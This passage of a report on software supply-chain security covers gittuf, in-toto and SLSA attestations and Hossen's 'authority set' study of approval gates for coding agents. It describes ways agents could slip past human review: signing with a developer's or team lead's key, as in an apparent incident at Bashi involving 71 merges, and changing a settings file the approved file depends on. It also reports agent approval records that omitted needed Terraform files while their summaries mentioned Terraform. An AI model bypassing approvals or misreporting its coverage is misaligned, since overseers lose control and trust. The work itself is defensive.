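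Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the added storage and checking time on the Git and Kubernetes repositories. The extra data increased storage by less than 4%. Checking rules for whole branches took under a tenth of a second per upload, but checking rules for individual folders in Kubernetes took 0.29 to 0.59 seconds. A computer catching up on 1,000 Kubernetes uploads needed nearly seven minutes. Anthropic reported 30,000 merges a day in September 2026. At a similar speed, every computer that checked them all would need almost three and a half hours a day. A company with that many changes would probably need simpler rules or faster software.

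The researchers also examined seven past attacks on source code and concluded that gittuf could have protected against all of them. In 2025 the financial data company Bloomberg was testing gittuf, and some open-source projects, including gittuf itself, were using it. That June, OpenSSF announced in *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) that it had promoted gittuf to the second stage of its project programme.

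A project gets full protection from gittuf only if every developer uses it. The tool can stop an agent that has its own key from approving changes, but not one that uses a developer's key.

### When the approved file stays the same but its effect changes

An attestation can name the right file but omit others that determine what will happen. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies this problem for deployments and for the commands that coding agents ask permission to run.

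Suppose the online shop's payment function reads its retry limit from a separate settings file. A team lead approves the function, and a gate stores the hash of only the function's file. If the agent later changes the retry limit, the hash of the approved file still matches.

Hossen defines a task's "authority set" as all the repository files the task is set up to read. An approval is "sound" if it covers every file in the set, and "exact" if it covers no others. Leaving out a file can let a dangerous change through, while including extra files only causes unnecessary requests to renew the approval.

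A pull request approval that names an exact commit avoids the problem, because the commit covers every file in the repository. Hossen recommends naming the commit wherever a task can run from a fixed one. This is less practical for a standing approval, such as permission for an agent to run the same deployment command for several weeks, because any new commit would end the approval.

Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories to see how often the problem could arise. In each repository, a workflow or other file that someone might approve depended on further files. The authority sets contained 2 to 44 files. The table shows how four kinds of standing approval would have performed over those commits.

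| What the approval covers | Commits that would require a new approval | Relevant commits it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| One approved file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| One exact commit | All 5,251 | 0 |

An approval tied to one file would therefore have missed 55% of the commits that changed something the task read. Those commits were ordinary changes, not attacks. An approval tied to the authority set would have needed renewal at about one commit in ten.

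Hossen chose only cases in which a file depended on others, so the 55% is not an estimate for software in general. One repository contributed 130 of the 296 missed commits, and without it the share falls to 44%. Even at 44%, a team that requires a code owner's approval for its deployment workflow, but not for the files the workflow uses, would often get no review of changes to what it deploys.

In one demonstration, the approved file contained a program that determines how many people must approve a risky change, but the required number was in a separate settings file. Hossen changed the number from one to zero in a local copy. A check on the program's file alone still passed, but a check on both files failed.

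### Whether agents can list the files an approval should cover

In June 2026, Hossen also asked two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write approval records for four tasks. In the 62 usable runs that allowed a record to cover several files, the agents computed the hash correctly in 61, and their records covered all the necessary files in 59.

In 16 runs of the same task, the agents produced five different selections of files. The task used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud services from text files. Two of Claude Code's records left out all 42 Terraform files, although the accompanying summaries mentioned Terraform. Both records had valid hashes, so a gate that relied on them would have accepted any change to the cloud services.

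The agents were also poor at recognising when one file was enough. When Hossen let them report that a single-file record was insufficient, they did so in 44 of 48 runs where it was insufficient and in 15 of 16 where one file was enough. The samples were small and came from models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models may choose files more consistently, but a gate still could not use the hash to check whether the selection was complete.

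Hossen therefore recommends that the gate compute the hash itself and get the list of files from a source it can check. This source could be the deployment tool's own record of its inputs, a reviewed list in the repository, or a rule that covers whole directories. The agent's list can serve as a suggestion. The gate should then run the task from the files it checked, so that nobody can change them between the check and the run.

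This also applies to in-toto, whose records can hold the hashes of all the input files. The project has to determine which files a given approval needs, because the layout does not. An authority set covers only files in the repository, so outside packages, passwords and the current state of cloud services need separate controls.

### What a complete set of attestations leaves open

Like any signature, an attestation shows which key was used to sign a statement about certain content, but not whether the statement is true. With the team lead's key, the agent sessions at Bashi could have signed valid attestations for all 71 merges that depended on their approvals.

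For some steps, other parties can test the statement. Several institutions independently rebuild packages for Debian, another version of Linux, and sign their results with in-toto. A user's computer can refuse to install a package unless a minimum number of them have produced an identical copy. This works because the same source code, built the same way, should produce exactly the same file.

A review has no such output to compare. Two engineers could sign attestations for the same commit whether they had read it closely or only glanced at the same agent-written summary. Under SLSA, reviews should cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, but SLSA's standard summary does not show whether they did. The shop could add a property meaning "a person read every changed line" and have the platform require reviewers to confirm it. A reviewer who confirmed it without reading every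 changed line would then be making a specific false statement, which an auditor could ask about in an interview.
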